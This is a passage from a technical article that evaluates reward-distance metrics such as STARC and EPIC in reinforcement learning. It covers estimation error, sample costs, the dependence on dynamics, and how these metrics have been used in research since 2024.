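| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the shaped reward's distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to the absolute values in the calculation, which make all noise positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the negative reward's distance was below its correct value of 2. Independent errors in the two canonical forms would explain both results, since they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards 1.41.

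Skalse and colleagues consider the estimates good enough for ranking rewards. But the reward with a second target is only 0.12 closer than a random one, and someone who didn't know the answer could easily take the shaped reward for a poor match. The experiment is also of little use for judging how well VAL removes redistribution, because Reacher is deterministic and the samples contained only possible transitions, so there was none to remove.

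### Costs and limits

Averaging over successors matters most when their canonical values vary widely, but this is also when it requires the most samples. For R_10, a single sampled successor of action a in x gives a canonical value of 10.7 or −9.7, while the correct average is 0.5. Even if V^π is exact, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes more than 10,000 samples for this one state and action. A simulator can supply them by repeatedly returning to the same state. A fixed dataset from a continuous environment may contain each state and action only once, so the user would need a model of the dynamics. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards, but such a dataset may not be enough to compute STARC in a random environment.

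Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating value functions such as V^π can take effort comparable to training policies, which comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid. However, evaluating a fixed policy is usually easier than finding the best one, and because π is the same for all rewards, one set of recorded trajectories can be reused for every reward. Their main experiments compare their own distance, SRRD, with EPIC and DARD but not with STARC, so the results don't show how much accuracy the extra computation would add.

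A STARC distance also applies only to the dynamics and discount used to compute it. For the base reward and R_2, the earlier change to one action raises the distance from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for learning methods that can't detect redistribution, any change in dynamics, however small, puts some pair of rewards that fit the same training data at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it, under the new dynamics. The same is true of a change in discount for methods that can't detect shaping, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a serious limitation, since anyone who can train an agent in an environment can sample from it. But someone who has to approve a reward before knowing where it will be used can't sample from that environment.

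The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. One can still estimate the distances in continuous environments, as in Reacher, but the proof of soundness relies on all norms being equivalent, which holds only in finite dimensions.

STARC distances also assume that the user has removed all unreachable states. In the earlier variant with an unreachable state z, suppose a second reward differs from the first only by giving 10 for action a in z. Every policy has the same return under both rewards, but the STARC distance between them is 0.65 if z stays in the calculation.

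### Use since 2024

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the L2 STARC metric to study how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the learned reward ends up more than ε from the true one. If a method assumes an optimal demonstrator, no error is tolerable once ε is small enough, except in environments with one state and two actions. This is because even a correct model can't distinguish rewards that fit the same optimal behaviour, such as the even and uneven rewards, and so can't guarantee a distance below 0.34.

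EPIC is still used in applied work. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports lower EPIC distances after fine-tuning models that compute rewards from images and text, and presents this as evidence of closer alignment with the true reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score a benchmark of reward predictions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function. On ten robot-arm tasks and four other simulated control tasks, all the methods produced rewards much closer to the reference reward than chance, but further revision did not bring them closer. Rank correlations between EPIC distance and benchmark score were −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

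STARC might not have done much better there. It would have kept impossible transitions out of the canonical forms, but the sampled transitions came from a competent policy, so the comparison could still miss errors in states that such a policy avoids, as happened with Mirage.

Some researchers compare rankings of trajectories instead. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposed this measure and showed that shaping and scaling do not affect it under suitable conditions. The 2026 paper chose it because training policies in its environments required too much computation, and because it compares how two rewards rank all trajectories, including poor ones. But redistribution can change how individual trajectories rank, so the coefficient can distinguish between equivalent rewards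 such as the base reward and R_10. To ignore this difference, the comparison has to use each policy's average return over the trajectories it produces.
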